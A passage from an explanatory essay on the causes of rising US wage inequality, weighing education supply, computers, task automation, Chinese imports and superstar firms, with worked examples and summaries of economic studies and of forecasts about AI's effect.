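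A large estimate for automation's share of the divergence therefore doesn't rule out a large role for weaker unions. Adding up the older causes until they reach 100 per cent also wouldn't show that AI has had no effect. Rothman and Greenland describe scientists making this mistake about cancer. When a 1970s paper attributed as much as 40 per cent of cases to exposure at work, critics objected that smoking, diet and alcohol had not left that much to explain. The timing, however, does rule out AI as a cause of the gap that existed before 2022.

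### Who claims what

Few people in the public debate claim that AI started the divergence. Hu Yanping, a professor at Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, denies it in *智能经济并不必然走向K型经济* (2026) ("The intelligent economy need not become K-shaped"). He cites Yellen's letter and says that AI is not the culprit and cannot be blamed for everything. But he accepts that AI may be making a K-shaped economy form faster, and thinks that taxes, social insurance and the way companies use AI can still change the outcome.

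Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, told Roytburg that the productivity gains behind record profit margins and the low labour share largely predate AI. Roytburg adds, without quoting him, that AI has so far delivered only further concentration. Daco expects new technology to favour large firms at first, and he thinks the labour share could fall below 50 per cent. His view of the past is therefore compatible with AI widening the gap in future.

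Fink thinks AI could accelerate the divergence. In his letter, he uses "K-shaped" to describe companies. He notes that Walmart reached a record valuation two weeks after the department store Saks went bankrupt, and writes that AI "may accelerate this trend further". He argues separately that AI could repeat, on a larger scale, the post-1989 pattern of wealth going to people who own assets. Bove (2026), in *Billionaire Larry Fink says you're wrong*, treats the two arguments as one. Both of Fink's arguments are warnings about the future, and he acknowledges that his job has shaped his faith in investing.

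Krugman also expects AI to speed up the divergence, by weakening demand for labour. Kim Sawyer of the University of Melbourne argues in *Artificial inequality in the age of AI* that AI is already speeding it up through share prices, which it has pushed up much as low interest rates did before.

Innes McFee, chief executive of the forecasting firm Oxford Economics, comes closest to saying that AI sustains the divergence. He told Fortune that AI would probably maintain the K shape until at least 2035, though it could eventually even out wealth. The headline of Pringle's *Get used to the K-shaped economy* (2026) gives only the first half of that forecast.

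Others think AI could either narrow or widen the divergence. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026), Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, describes scenarios in which AI narrows inequality by helping less experienced workers most, or widens it by displacing workers and enriching a few firms. He declines to predict which will happen, and says there has been little evidence so far of job losses across the economy. In *热AI，冷消费* (2026) ("Hot AI, cold consumption"), Liu Chenjie argues that AI could close China's K-shaped divide if it spreads to traditional industries and the state protects people who lose work, but would widen it if the gains stay with a few companies and highly skilled workers.

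The Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore* reports a survey in which most economists expected AI to raise growth a little without departing much from historical patterns. They thought rapid improvement in AI was unlikely but plausible, and expected that it would increase inequality and eliminate millions of jobs.

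## Computers and the demand for educated workers

If any technology started the divergence, it was most likely the computer, which is also the nearest precedent for AI. Computers were spreading through American offices around 1980, when pay began to diverge. Many labour economists explain the widening pay gap by skill-biased technical change, meaning technical progress that raises demand for educated workers more than for others. For example, a bank that computerises its accounts may want more analysts and fewer filing clerks, and if analysts are scarce, their pay rises.

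How much analysts' pay rises depends on how many analysts there are. The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described this in 1974 as a race between education and technology, and Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz of Harvard used the phrase as the title of their 2008 book. The pay gap between graduates and other workers narrows when the number of graduates grows faster than employers' demand for them, and widens when it grows more slowly.

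### The race as an equation

Katz and Murphy (1992), in *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*, put the race into a form that economists still use. They sorted American workers into "college equivalents" and "high-school equivalents", with people who had some college counted partly in each group. The college wage premium, which is the pay of the first group relative to the second, then follows from supply and demand:

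ln(w_C ÷ w_H) = (1 ÷ σ) × [D − ln(L_C ÷ L_H)]

Here w_C and w_H are the wages of the college and high-school groups, and L_C and L_H are the labour they supply. D is an index of how strongly employers' demand favours the college group. The equation assumes that employers pay each group what its work adds to output.

The remaining term, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily employers use one group in place of the other. If graduates' pay falls by 1 per cent relative to that of other workers, employers raise the ratio of graduates to others by σ per cent. The smaller σ is, the more the premium has to fall for employers to take on a given influx of new graduates.

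Katz and Murphy estimated the equation from 25 years of the government's household survey, covering about 1.4 million workers. A 1 per cent rise in the relative supply of graduates lowered their relative wage by about 0.7 per cent, so σ is about 1.4. Growing demand for graduates would have raised their wage premium by about 3.3 per cent a year if their relative supply had stayed constant. Supply grew unusually fast for most of the 1970s, when the premium fell, and slowly in the 1980s, when it rose. The premium fell and rose most among people new to work. Young graduates earned 1.61 times as much as young high-school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times as much in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987.

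The weak point is that D cannot be observed. Katz and Murphy inferred it from wages and supply, so D includes anything else that raised graduates' relative pay, such as weaker unions, which can then be mistaken for technology. They therefore checked where the extra demand came from. If imports or the decline of manufacturing had been responsible, jobs should have moved from some industries and occupations to others. Such moves accounted for only about a third of the growth in demand. Most of it happened within industries and occupations, where employers hired more graduates even as graduates became more expensive. One would expect this pattern from a new technology, but it does not show which technology was responsible.

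### What happens when the supply of graduates slows

In *Extending the Race between Education and Technology*, Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) fitted the same equation to data from 1914 to 2017 and estimated σ at 1.62. The table gives their growth rates in log points a year, which are close to percentages.

| | Relative supply | Relative demand | College premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1979 | 3.07 | 2.72 | −0.22 |
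| 1979–2017 | 2.13 | 3.30 | 0.72 |
| of which 1979–1999 | 2.28 | 4.21 | 1.19 |
| of which 1999–2017 | 1.96 | 2.28 | 0.20 |

In each row, the growth of the premium is demand growth minus supply growth, divided by 1.62.

In 1979 the growth of supply slowed from 3.07 to 2.13 a year. If demand had kept growing at its old rate of 2.72, the premium would have grown by (2.72 − 2.13) ÷ 1.62, or 0.36 a year, instead of shrinking by 0.22. Graduates earned about 49 per cent more than high-school workers in 1979, and by 2017 they would have earned about 71 per cent more, without any acceleration in technology. In fact demand growth rose to 3.30, so the premium grew by 0.72 a year, twice the rate it would otherwise have had, and graduates' lead reached 96 per cent by 2017.

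The growth rate of the premium therefore changed by 0.94. The slowdown in supply accounts for 0.58 of that, or 62 per cent, and faster demand for the other 38 per cent. Supply slowed because gains in schooling shrank. Average schooling rose by 0.79 years per decade among Americans born between 1876 and 1951, but by only 0.29 years per decade among those born between 1951 and 1987.

The 62 per cent explains why the premium behaved differently after 1979 than before, but it does not show that technology mattered less than schooling. The premium's rise required both growing demand for graduates and slow growth in their supply. If demand had stopped growing in 1979, the same equation implies that the premium would have fallen by 1.3 a year and that graduates would have earned less than high-school workers by 2017. The actual fall would have been smaller, because fewer people would have gone to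 college.

According to Goldin and Katz's *Long Run Changes in US Wage Structure*, technology has raised demand for educated workers for at least a century, but pay gaps narrowed for most of the twentieth century because the supply of these workers grew even faster. On this account, computers continued an old trend, and pay gaps widened when supply began to grow more slowly than demand.

### How much of the wage gap education explains

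The college premium is only one part of wage inequality. To measure how large a part, Autor, Goldin and Katz first estimated how much an extra year of education raised pay in 1980, 2000 and 2017. A year of college raised it by about 8, 13 and 15 per cent respectively, and a year of postgraduate study by 7, 14 and 19 per cent, while the return to a year of ordinary schooling hardly changed. They then recalculated the wages of 1980 workers using the later returns to education, recalculated the wages of later workers using the 1980 returns, and averaged the two results.

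The higher return to education explains 75 per cent of the increase in the variance of log wages from 1980 to 2000 and 38 per cent of the increase from 2000 to 2017, although inequality grew about as fast in both periods. Most of the later increase was among people with similar education, especially college graduates. Inequality among workers without college barely changed after 2000. A model with a single wage for all graduates cannot explain why some graduates' wages grew faster than others'.

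Another difficulty is that the table shows growth in demand for graduates slowing from 4.21 a year in the 1980s and 1990s to 2.28 a year after 1999, when the internet was spreading through the economy. Autor, Goldin and Katz call the slowdown puzzling and date its start to the early 1990s. They found no sign in the demand trend of a disruptive effect from computers, robots or AI, though they say an analysis with only two groups of workers might miss one.

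### Computers, pencils and pay

Alan Krueger (1991) offered more direct evidence about technology in *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure*. He compared American workers who used a computer at work with similar workers who did not, and found that the users earned roughly 10 to 15 per cent more. The share of workers using one rose from about a quarter in 1984 to 37 per cent in 1989. Graduates were much more likely to use one, so the spread of computers could, by Krueger's calculation, account for between a third and a half of the increase in the return to education in the 1980s.

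But people who use computers may differ from those who don't in ways that surveys don't record. DiNardo and Pischke (1996) tested this in *The Returns to Computer Use Revisited*, using three large German surveys that asked workers which tools they used. They found that German computer users had much the same pay advantage as American ones, then ran the same calculation for other tools. The table shows how much more the users of each tool earned than non-users with similar education, experience and other characteristics, again in log points.

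| | 1979 | 1985/86 | 1991/92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | 11.2 | 15.7 | 17.1 |
| Pen or pencil | 12.2 | 11.2 | 12.7 |
| Telephone | 13.1 | 11.5 | 13.6 |
| Working while sitting | 10.5 | 10.2 | – |
| Hand tool, such as a hammer | −11.7 | −8.7 | −9.2 |

DiNardo and Pischke argue that computer users' higher pay may not show that computers changed the wage structure in the 1980s, because workers who use pencils, telephones and chairs also earn more. All of these go with office jobs, which pay better and attract people with skills that don't show up in years of schooling, and the same could be true of computers. Krueger had tried to rule this out by controlling for test scores and school grades, but in the German data, controlling for grades and fathers' occupations made little difference to the pencil premium either.

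Two further results count against Krueger. He had found that pay rose faster in occupations where computer use grew faster, but DiNardo and Pischke found that this link vanished once they accounted for workers' initial education levels in each occupation. They also cite a French study that followed the same workers over time. Computer users earned 7 per cent more than non-users, but workers who started using a computer gained less than 1 per cent. A similar British study still found about two-thirds of the pay gap, although it could not separate the effect of computer use from the faster pay growth of skilled workers.

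In the German figures, the computer premium grew over the period while the pencil premium did not change, so the two tools are not equivalent. When DiNardo and Pischke included all the tools in one calculation for 1991/92, the computer premium was 12.6 and the pencil premium 3.6. The surveys cannot show whether computers made their users more productive or were spreading to better-paid jobs.

A premium for using computers may also never have been the right test of skill-biased technical change. If computers make a skill scarce, competition between employers should raise the pay of everyone who has the skill, including those who work without a computer. In 1979 nearly a tenth of German workers knew how to use a computer but didn't use one at work, and most of the premium was associated with knowing how to use a computer rather than using one on the job. So the pencil result removes the most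 direct evidence for the theory but doesn't refute it.

Germany is harder for the theory to explain. The share of German workers using computers rose from 8.5 per cent in 1979 to about a third in 1991/92, close to the American level, yet the return to skill did not rise. Pay setting was more centralised in Germany than in the United States, which may have limited the pay gap between skilled and less skilled workers. If so, computers alone were not enough to widen the gap, and American institutions contributed to its growth in the United States.

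### The objection from timing

In 2002 DiNardo and David Card criticized the theory more broadly. They argued that American wage inequality had jumped once, in the early 1980s, and levelled off by the middle of the decade. Computers kept spreading and improving through the 1990s, so if they were the cause, inequality should have kept growing. DiNardo and Card attributed most of the jump to inflation eroding the minimum wage. *Computers and the Wage Structure*, a paper from the Levy Economics Institute, also holds that inequality grew too early for computers to have played the main role.

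In the main reply, *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality*, Autor, Katz and Kearney (2008) separated the upper half of the wage distribution from the lower half. The gap between the median and the bottom jumped in the early 1980s, then stopped growing or shrank. But among men, the gap between the 90th percentile and the median grew by about 1 per cent a year, almost without a break, from 1980 to 2005, and accounted for about 80 per cent of the rise in the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. A lower minimum wage cannot explain why the wages of well-paid workers rose faster than the median.

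Each side is right about one of the ratios. Economic Policy Institute figures for men and women together show that three-quarters of the 1979–2019 rise in the 90/10 ratio had happened by 1989, compared with less than a third of the rise in the 90/50 ratio. The minimum wage is therefore a plausible cause of much of the early jump in the 90/10 ratio, as Autor, Katz and Kearney accept, but the long rise in the 90/50 ratio needs a cause that lasted beyond the 1980s.

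Defenders of the theory can also explain the jump without a burst of new technology. If demand for graduates grew steadily while supply growth slowed abruptly around 1980, the premium would have surged. But this explanation weakens the case against computers, because it assumes demand grew at the same pace before and after the personal computer arrived. Whether demand growth did speed up in the 1980s depends on σ. Katz and Murphy found that with a σ of 1 or less, demand grew fairly steadily from 1963 to 1987, whereas with higher values its growth slowed in the 1970s and accelerated sharply in the 1980s.

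The slower growth in demand for educated workers after 1990 is harder to explain. Autor, Katz and Kearney acknowledge the slowdown and suggest that computers helped professionals but replaced people in mid-level jobs made up of routine tasks. Simply dividing workers by education would miss this pattern.

### Why the model misses the top 1 per cent

Much of the divergence took place in very high incomes, which this research could barely measure because the household survey records earnings only up to a ceiling. Katz and Murphy assumed that everyone above it earned 1.45 times the ceiling, and Autor, Katz and Kearney left the top and bottom 3 per cent out of their chart of wage changes because the ceiling made the data there of little use.

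Graduates' relative pay also rose much less than that of top earners. Between 1979 and 2017, graduates' pay rose by about 32 per cent relative to that of high-school workers. Between 1979 and 2023, the average wage of the top 1 per cent almost doubled relative to that of the bottom 90 per cent, according to the Economic Policy Institute. Most graduates earn far less than the top 1 per cent, so a rise in the average graduate's pay cannot explain why the pay of a few grew so much faster than everyone else's. The growing return to postgraduate degrees helps to explain the pay of doctors and lawyers, but economists have other explanations for executive and finance pay. The equation also leaves out profits and dividends.

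### The college premium since 2000

The college wage premium roughly doubled between 1980 and 2000, to 79 per cent, and then stalled. In 2023 it was slightly below its 2000 level, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *What happened to the college wage premium*. In *Explaining Stagnation in the College Wage Premium*, Bengali, Valletta and Zhao (2025) attribute the stall mainly to demand, specifically slower skill-biased technical change. The 90/50 wage ratio kept rising until about 2016, so the average college premium contributed little to its rise after 2000.

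The college wage premium has fallen since the pandemic. The San Francisco Fed's *Falling College Wage Premiums by Race and Ethnicity* (2023) attributes the first part of the fall to faster pay rises for high-school graduates in an unusually tight labour market; college graduates' pay growth had not slowed. *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026) puts the premium at 0.626 in logs in 2022 and 0.575 in 2026, so college graduates' pay lead shrank from about 87 to 78 per cent. (These levels are not comparable with the Minneapolis Fed's, which are based on different data.) The premium is back at its mid-1990s level, and the study attributes about a third of the fall to AI, according to The College Investor's *Student Debt Hit $1.86 Trillion As The Payoff From A College Degree* (2026).

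The 2026 study also concludes that relative demand for graduates has entered its first sustained decline in a series that begins in 1914. Under the race equation, a small change in σ could reverse that conclusion. The premium fell by about 1.3 log points a year, so with a σ of 1.62, supply must have outgrown demand by about 2.1 log points a year. If supply kept growing at its 1999–2017 rate of 1.96, demand shrank by about 0.1 a year. With Katz and Murphy's σ of 1.41, demand would have grown by nearly 0.2 a year. In either case, demand for graduates barely changed, after rising by more than 4 per cent a year in the 1980s and 1990s.

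## Automation of routine tasks

The model of a race between education and technology divides workers into two groups, graduates and everyone else. It does not explain what computers do that makes employers want more graduates. *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) addresses this question by examining the tasks that make up a job.

### Which tasks computers took over

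Autor and his colleagues call a task routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Moving a windscreen into place on an assembly line is routine, and so is most bookkeeping. A task is nonroutine if people can do it without being able to spell out the rules. Most adults can easily drive through city traffic or read a scrawled cheque, but in 2003 nobody could write the rules for either in a form a computer could use.

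Machines had been replacing repetitive manual work since the Industrial Revolution. Computers can store and process information, so they began to take over office work too, including the kind of clerical work for which nineteenth-century technology had created a great many jobs.

| | Routine | Nonroutine |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Repetitive assembly: computers replace workers | Driving in traffic: little direct effect |
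| Cognitive | Bookkeeping, connecting phone calls: computers replace workers | Solving new problems, persuading, managing: computers make workers more productive |

In their model, an employer will not pay a clerk more for routine work than it would cost to have a computer do it. As computing gets cheaper, pay for routine work falls, and workers who can do something else move to other tasks. Cheaper routine work also makes the remaining tasks more valuable. For example, a lawyer who can quickly search case law produces better research.

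Autor and colleagues measured changes in work by combining a government catalogue of each occupation's tasks with census and survey data for 1960 to 1998. Routine work began to decline in the 1970s, mainly in the industries that were computerising fastest, and the decline accelerated in each later decade. It occurred at every level of education, so the growing number of graduates cannot be the main reason for it. They estimate that changes in tasks explain 60 per cent of the growth in relative demand for graduates from 1970 to 1998. Almost half of that effect came from changes in the tasks done within the same occupations.

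Routine tasks were most common in middle-paying jobs, such as clerical work and machine operation. Cleaners and care workers earned less, but their work was harder to program, as was that of managers and professionals. In the 1990s employment grew at the top and bottom of the pay scale and shrank in the middle. Economists began to call this pattern job polarisation in the 2000s. The term refers to the number of jobs. Growth in low-paid jobs does not necessarily raise their pay, because people who lose clerical jobs may compete for them.

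### How automation can lower pay while output rises

Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale built a model of wages based on tasks. In their model, described in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), an economy produces output by combining many tasks, and firms assign each task to the workers or machines that can do it most cheaply. Automation means that machines take over a task that people used to do. Improving a drill is not automation in this sense, because a machine was already doing the drilling.

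In a hypothetical economy with an annual output of $10 million, ten tasks each earn a tenth of the total. A hundred clerks do four of the tasks, a hundred technicians do another four, and machines do the other two. Then a new machine takes over one of the clerks' tasks at about two-thirds of the clerks' cost. Output rises to $12 million, partly because firms use more machines.

| | Clerks' tasks | Technicians' tasks | Machines' tasks | Output | Pay per clerk | Pay per technician |
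|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 4 | 4 | 2 | $10m | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| After automation | 3 | 4 | 3 | $12m | $36,000 | $48,000 |
| After a new clerical task | 4 | 4 | 3 | $12m | $43,600 | $43,600 |

The clerks now do three-tenths of the tasks instead of four-tenths. If output had stayed the same, their pay would have fallen to $30,000. This fall is the displacement effect. But each task now brings in $1.2 million instead of $1 million, and this productivity effect raises their pay to $36,000. The technicians have lost no tasks, so they get only the productivity effect. Average pay rises by 5 per cent, while the clerks' pay falls by 10 per cent. Output would have had to grow by a third to keep the clerks' pay from falling.

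The last row adds an eleventh task that only clerks can do and, for simplicity, keeps output at $12 million. New tasks like this can reverse the loss, as they have before. Farming employed 41 per cent of American workers in 1900 and 2 per cent in 2000. According to Quartz, displaced farm workers and their descendants moved into manufacturing, services and professions that had not existed before. But a new occupation may come too late for the person who lost the old one and benefit only their descendants.

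For small changes, and leaving out new tasks, the model gives:

change in a group's wage ≈ (1 ÷ λ) × (growth in output − share of the group's tasks lost)

The symbol λ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. It equals 1 in the example above, but Acemoglu and Restrepo set it at 0.5, which doubles both effects. At that value, if a group loses 10 per cent of its tasks while output grows by 3 per cent, its wage falls by about 14 per cent. In the full model, the group then competes with other workers for their tasks, which reduces its own loss and shifts some of it to them.

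### Testing the model on American wages

In 2022 Acemoglu and Restrepo applied the model to 500 groups of American workers, defined by education, sex, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. No dataset records how many tasks each group has lost to machines, so they estimated it. For each industry, they multiplied three numbers and then added up the results, using a formula that Acemoglu and Restrepo (2022) give in *Supplement to “Tasks, Automation, and the Rise in U.S. Wage Inequality”*:

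- the share of the group's wages that it earns in that industry
- how concentrated the group is in routine jobs there, compared with the industry's average
- the percentage fall in the industry's labour share, or the part of that fall due to automation

When machines take over tasks, less of an industry's income goes to workers, so the fall in its labour share can be used to estimate how many tasks workers have lost. Suppose a group earns 40 per cent of its wages in car making and is 1.5 times as concentrated in routine jobs there as the industry's average, and automation has cut the industry's labour share by 20 per cent. If the group's other industries had no automation, it has lost 0.4 × 1.5 × 0.2, or 12 per cent, of its tasks.

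The 2025 paper uses each industry's adoption of robots, specialised software and dedicated machinery to isolate the part due to automation. Together these account for half of the differences in how labour shares changed across 49 industries. By this measure, groups with postgraduate degrees lost few tasks between 1980 and 2016, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the wage scale lost 15 to 20 per cent of theirs.

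The regression then asks whether the groups that lost more tasks also had worse wage growth:

change in log wage, 1980–2016 = β × task displacement + controls + unexplained remainder

In the 2025 version, Acemoglu and Restrepo find that a group with 10 percentage points more task displacement had wage growth about 24 log points lower, which left its wage about 21 per cent lower relative to other groups. Differences in displacement explain 66 per cent of the variation in wage changes between groups. Controlling for sex, education, work in manufacturing and the growth of different industries reduces the estimates to 19 log points and 53 per cent of the variation. The 2022 study attributed 50 to 70 per cent of changes in the wage structure to automation.

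The education control matters most for the argument about technology because it lets the regression compare groups that have the same level of schooling but work in different industries and jobs. The result therefore shows more than that less educated workers fell behind, which could have many causes other than technology.

### What the 50 to 70 per cent covers

The figure covers only gaps between the average wages of groups, such as young women with degrees and older men without them. It leaves out gaps within a group, so it misses most of the gains of the top 1 per cent, because a chief executive's pay is averaged with that of other graduates of the same age. It also excludes profits and dividends, since the data cover only wages.

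The omitted part is large. *The failure of automation and skill gaps to explain wage suppression*, from the Economic Policy Institute, estimates that roughly 60 per cent of the rise in wage inequality occurred within education groups. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 500 groups are much narrower, so less of the rise would lie within them, but a good deal still would. If widening gaps between those groups made up half of the total rise, for example, explaining 60 per cent of that widening would explain 30 per cent of the total.

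The regression also measures only relative wages. Exposed groups could fall behind because their own pay fell or because everyone else's rose faster. To tell which happened, Acemoglu and Restrepo had to use the full model, which includes competition between groups for tasks. In the 2025 version, automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in inequality between groups since 1980.

### Automating the well-paid jobs first

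Of that 52 per cent, 10 percentage points come from a mechanism that the 2022 study left out. Some jobs pay more than the same worker could earn elsewhere, perhaps because of a union contract, a licence, or an employer who pays extra to keep people working hard. Economists call the excess a rent. A firm saves more by automating a job that pays a rent, so firms tend to automate these jobs first.

Suppose a worker earns $27 an hour in a job like this and could earn $20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the same work for $24. The firm saves $3 an hour by installing the machine, but the worker loses $7 by changing jobs, so together they are $4 worse off. This loss arises because the machine costs $24 an hour, while the labour it replaces produces only $20 an hour in the worker's next job.

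Acemoglu and Restrepo looked for evidence of this within each group. If automation only reduced demand for a group, all its members' wages should fall by about the same percentage, but if it removed the jobs that paid rents, the group's higher-paid members should lose more. For every 10 percentage points of task displacement, wages fell by about 16 per cent in the lower two-fifths of the group and by 25 to 30 per cent between the 70th and 90th percentiles. At the 99th percentile, the fall was about as small as at the bottom, which the model predicts if machines still can't do some of the best-paid jobs.

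Higher pay can also compensate for unpleasant work, and automating unpleasant jobs is not wasteful in the same way. When Acemoglu and Restrepo adjusted wages for job quality, using a 1977 survey of working conditions, the estimated loss of rents fell by about a quarter. They also found that exposed groups had moved out of industries and occupations with unusually high pay or low quit rates, both of which suggest that a job is worth keeping. On average, the jobs that automation eliminated had paid about 35 per cent more than the workers' alternatives.

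Weaker unions could produce some of the same pattern, since the union wage premium is one of these rents and workers can lose it without automation. The controls for manufacturing and for shifts between industries only partly address this problem, so the estimate for rents is less reliable than the one for automation as a whole.

Lost rents would explain why automation did so little for productivity. They estimate that automation's cost savings raised productivity by 3 per cent over the 36 years, but that the loss of high-rent jobs cancelled 60 to 90 per cent of that gain. As Acemoglu told Dizikes (2026) in *Study*, an article for MIT News, "You can reduce costs while reducing productivity." Because productivity rose so little, workers who lost tasks got little back through growth.

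That article applies the 52 per cent to all growth in income inequality and attributes about a fifth of that growth to rents. In the paper, both figures concern wage gaps between groups. Rents account for a fifth of automation's contribution to the rise in those gaps, or about a tenth of the total rise.

Automation can narrow inequality within a group of workers while widening it between groups, because it removes the better-paid jobs that some of the group's members held. This fits the fact that inequality among workers without degrees stopped growing in the 1990s, but it doesn't explain the growing inequality among graduates.

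### Was it China instead?

Competition from Chinese imports, which economists call the China shock, is another explanation for the loss of factory jobs. *The China Syndrome* (2013), by David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson, compared American local labour markets according to what their factories made. Places that made goods China was beginning to export lost more manufacturing jobs than other places. Local factories might have been declining for other reasons, so the paper used China's exports to other rich countries to isolate the effect of its growing capacity. It attributed about a quarter of the fall in American manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition.

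*Untangling Trade and Technology* (2015), by the same three economists, compares the two explanations directly. The places most exposed to Chinese imports were mostly different from the places with the most routine work. Total employment fell in the areas exposed to imports. In areas with many routine jobs, middle-skill work declined but total employment did not. Trade and automation therefore probably had separate effects.

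Automation fits the timing of the long divergence in wages better than Chinese imports do. Those imports grew fastest after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, two decades after the wage gap opened, and they mainly affected manufacturing. Computers and robots were already replacing workers in the 1980s, and software affected offices as well as factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo's result also holds when they control for how much each group worked in manufacturing, which should account for much of the effect of Chinese imports.

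Trade and automation can still overlap as causes. A furniture maker that faces cheap imports may automate to survive, and studies of trade and studies of automation may both count the jobs it cuts.

EPI accepts that globalisation lowered the pay of workers without degrees, and says American trade policy made the damage worse. Its economists Lawrence Mishel and Josh Bivens had already responded, in an EPI press release, to an earlier paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo on robots. They called the paper's estimate high-quality, but Mishel blamed weak wage growth on deliberate policy on trade, collective bargaining, labour standards and unemployment.

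### Timing and measurement

EPI's main objection to the automation account is that firms were also automating in the 1950s and 1960s, when median wages rose and inequality did not. Anyone who attributes the later divergence to automation therefore has to explain what changed. EPI directed this objection at the older theories of skills and polarisation rather than at the 2022 study.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks stopped keeping pace with automation's displacement of workers. In a 2019 paper, *Automation and New Tasks*, they estimated that new tasks roughly offset displacement in the four decades after 1947, but that after 1987 displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed. Their explanation is reasonable, though they inferred new tasks from movements in industries' labour shares rather than counting them directly.

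Inequality after 2000 is harder to explain by automation. EPI calculates that the gap between the 95th percentile and the median grew by 0.76 log points a year from 1979 to 2000 and by 1.00 a year from 2000 to 2019, while growth in the college premium almost stopped. It also cites several studies that found no job polarisation after 1999. EPI argues that if automation was driving inequality, its effects should not have faded while the gap at the top was growing faster.

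The task model avoids part of this objection. It does not require employment to grow at the bottom or the premium for the average graduate to rise, since graduates in routine office jobs can lose tasks too. But it does not explain why the 95th percentile pulled away faster after 2000 unless automation sped up or its gains went increasingly to well-paid workers. The headline estimate cannot settle this because it compares 1980 with 2016 and does not show when in between the effect was strongest.

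Another weakness of the estimate is that it has no direct measure of automation for the early 1980s, when pay at the bottom fell most sharply relative to the middle. The wage data begin in 1980, but the industry data in the 2025 paper begin in 1987, so Acemoglu and Restrepo scale up the later changes to cover all 36 years.

The labour share may fall for reasons other than automation, such as firms gaining the power to raise prices, so Acemoglu and Restrepo measure automation using only the part of the fall that robots, software and machinery predict. In their 2022 study, they also found that controlling for market power did not change the relationship between displacement and wages. This makes it less likely that they mistook market power for automation, although industries that bought robots may have differed in ways that no control captures.

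They also assume that firms automated only routine tasks, and that every group within an industry lost its routine tasks at the same rate. If firms automated older men's routine work more often than young women's, for instance, the measure would understate the older men's losses.

### Robots and software, not generative AI

Despite these weaknesses, Acemoglu and Restrepo's study is the strongest evidence that technology caused part of the divergence. The race equation measures technology only indirectly, through wages and the supply of educated workers, and Krueger's computer premium may reflect which workers used computers rather than the effect of using them. Acemoglu and Restrepo use the machines and software that industries bought to predict which groups should lose, and they find those losses even among people with the same education. Their estimate of 52 per cent depends on many assumptions,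 but it would have to be many times too high for automation to have played only a trivial part in the gaps between groups.

The technologies studied are welding robots, machine tools and office software. The wage data end in the mid-2010s, years before generative AI came into wide use, and the method assumes that only routine tasks can be automated. In 2003 Autor and colleagues noted that neural networks, on which generative AI is now built, had played little part in the computer revolution. They listed forming persuasive arguments and solving novel problems among the things that very few computer systems could do. Generative AI now does both, so a group's share of routine work in 1980 is a poor guide to how much of its work AI can automate.

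## Market concentration and the falling labour share

Acemoglu and Restrepo used falls in industries' labour shares to track automation. But an industry's labour share can also fall without automation, if customers move to firms that pay out little of their revenue in wages. Economists call these firms superstars if they are also very productive and have a large market share. Google and Apple are common examples.

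### How the labour share can fall when no firm cuts its own

Suppose an industry consists of two firms. The ordinary firm pays 70 per cent of its value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) in wages, and the superstar pays 40 per cent. Customers then move from the ordinary firm to the superstar.

| | Labour share | Value added before | Wages before | Value added after | Wages after |
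|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary firm | 70% | 80 | 56 | 50 | 35 |
| Superstar | 40% | 20 | 8 | 50 | 20 |
| Industry | | 100 | 64 | 100 | 55 |

The industry's labour share falls from 64 to 55 per cent, although neither firm's labour share has changed. If both firms had raised their labour shares by 2 points, the industry's would still have fallen, to 57 per cent.

A superstar's labour share can be low because its markup is high. The markup is the ratio of a product's price to the cost of making one more unit. If a firm cannot influence the wages it has to pay, then:

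labour share = α ÷ markup

Here α is the percentage by which output grows when the firm uses 1 per cent more labour. If α is 0.84 for both firms, the ordinary firm's markup is 1.2 and the superstar's is 2.1.

### Superstar firms in the census

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *The Fall of the Labor Share and the Rise of Superstar Firms*, looked for this pattern in the US Economic Census, which the government carries out every five years. Their data cover 676 industries, with about four-fifths of American jobs and output, from 1982 to 2012. Sales became more concentrated in all six sectors they studied. In retail, for example, the four largest firms in an industry had 22 per cent of its sales on average, and their share grew by more than 2 percentage points every five years.

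The labour share fell most in industries where concentration rose most. If the four largest firms in a manufacturing industry gained 10 percentage points of market share over five years, the industry's labour share typically fell 1.5 percentage points more than in an industry where they gained nothing. Imports explain the decline less well. Manufacturing industries that faced more foreign competition lost jobs, but their labour shares did not fall more than in other manufacturing industries.

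Autor and his colleagues divided the fall in manufacturing's labour share into four parts, first using wages alone and then using total compensation, which includes benefits such as health insurance.

| Change from 1982 to 2012, in percentage points | Wages | All compensation |
|---|---|---|
| Average surviving firm | −2.9 | −0.2 |
| Reallocation among surviving firms | −13.2 | −18.7 |
| Firms closing | −5.1 | −5.5 |
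| Firms opening | +5.2 | +5.9 |
| Total | −16.1 | −18.5 |

The average in the top row counts every firm equally, so it mainly describes small firms, and it hardly moved. Nearly all of the fall came from the growing weight of large firms with low labour shares. But the reallocation figure also grows if large firms cut their own labour shares without gaining any sales, so it does not exactly match the pure shift in the worked example.

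Outside manufacturing, the census records payroll and sales but not value added. Sales moved towards firms with low payrolls relative to sales in every sector, but the average firm's payroll grew relative to its sales, and the two changes largely cancelled out. Over the thirty years, payroll as a share of sales fell by 0.9 percentage points in retail and by less than 0.1 points in wholesale, and rose slightly in services. The national accounts show a clearer fall in these sectors, but the census evidence that superstar firms substantially lowered the labour share comes mostly from manufacturing.

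### Have markups risen?

If sales are moving to firms with high markups, the average markup should be rising. The difficulty is that company accounts don't record the cost of making one more unit. De Loecker, Eeckhout and Unger (2020), in *The Rise of Market Power and the Macroeconomic Implications*, inferred it from what firms spend on variable inputs, meaning those they can quickly adjust:

markup = output elasticity × (sales ÷ variable costs)

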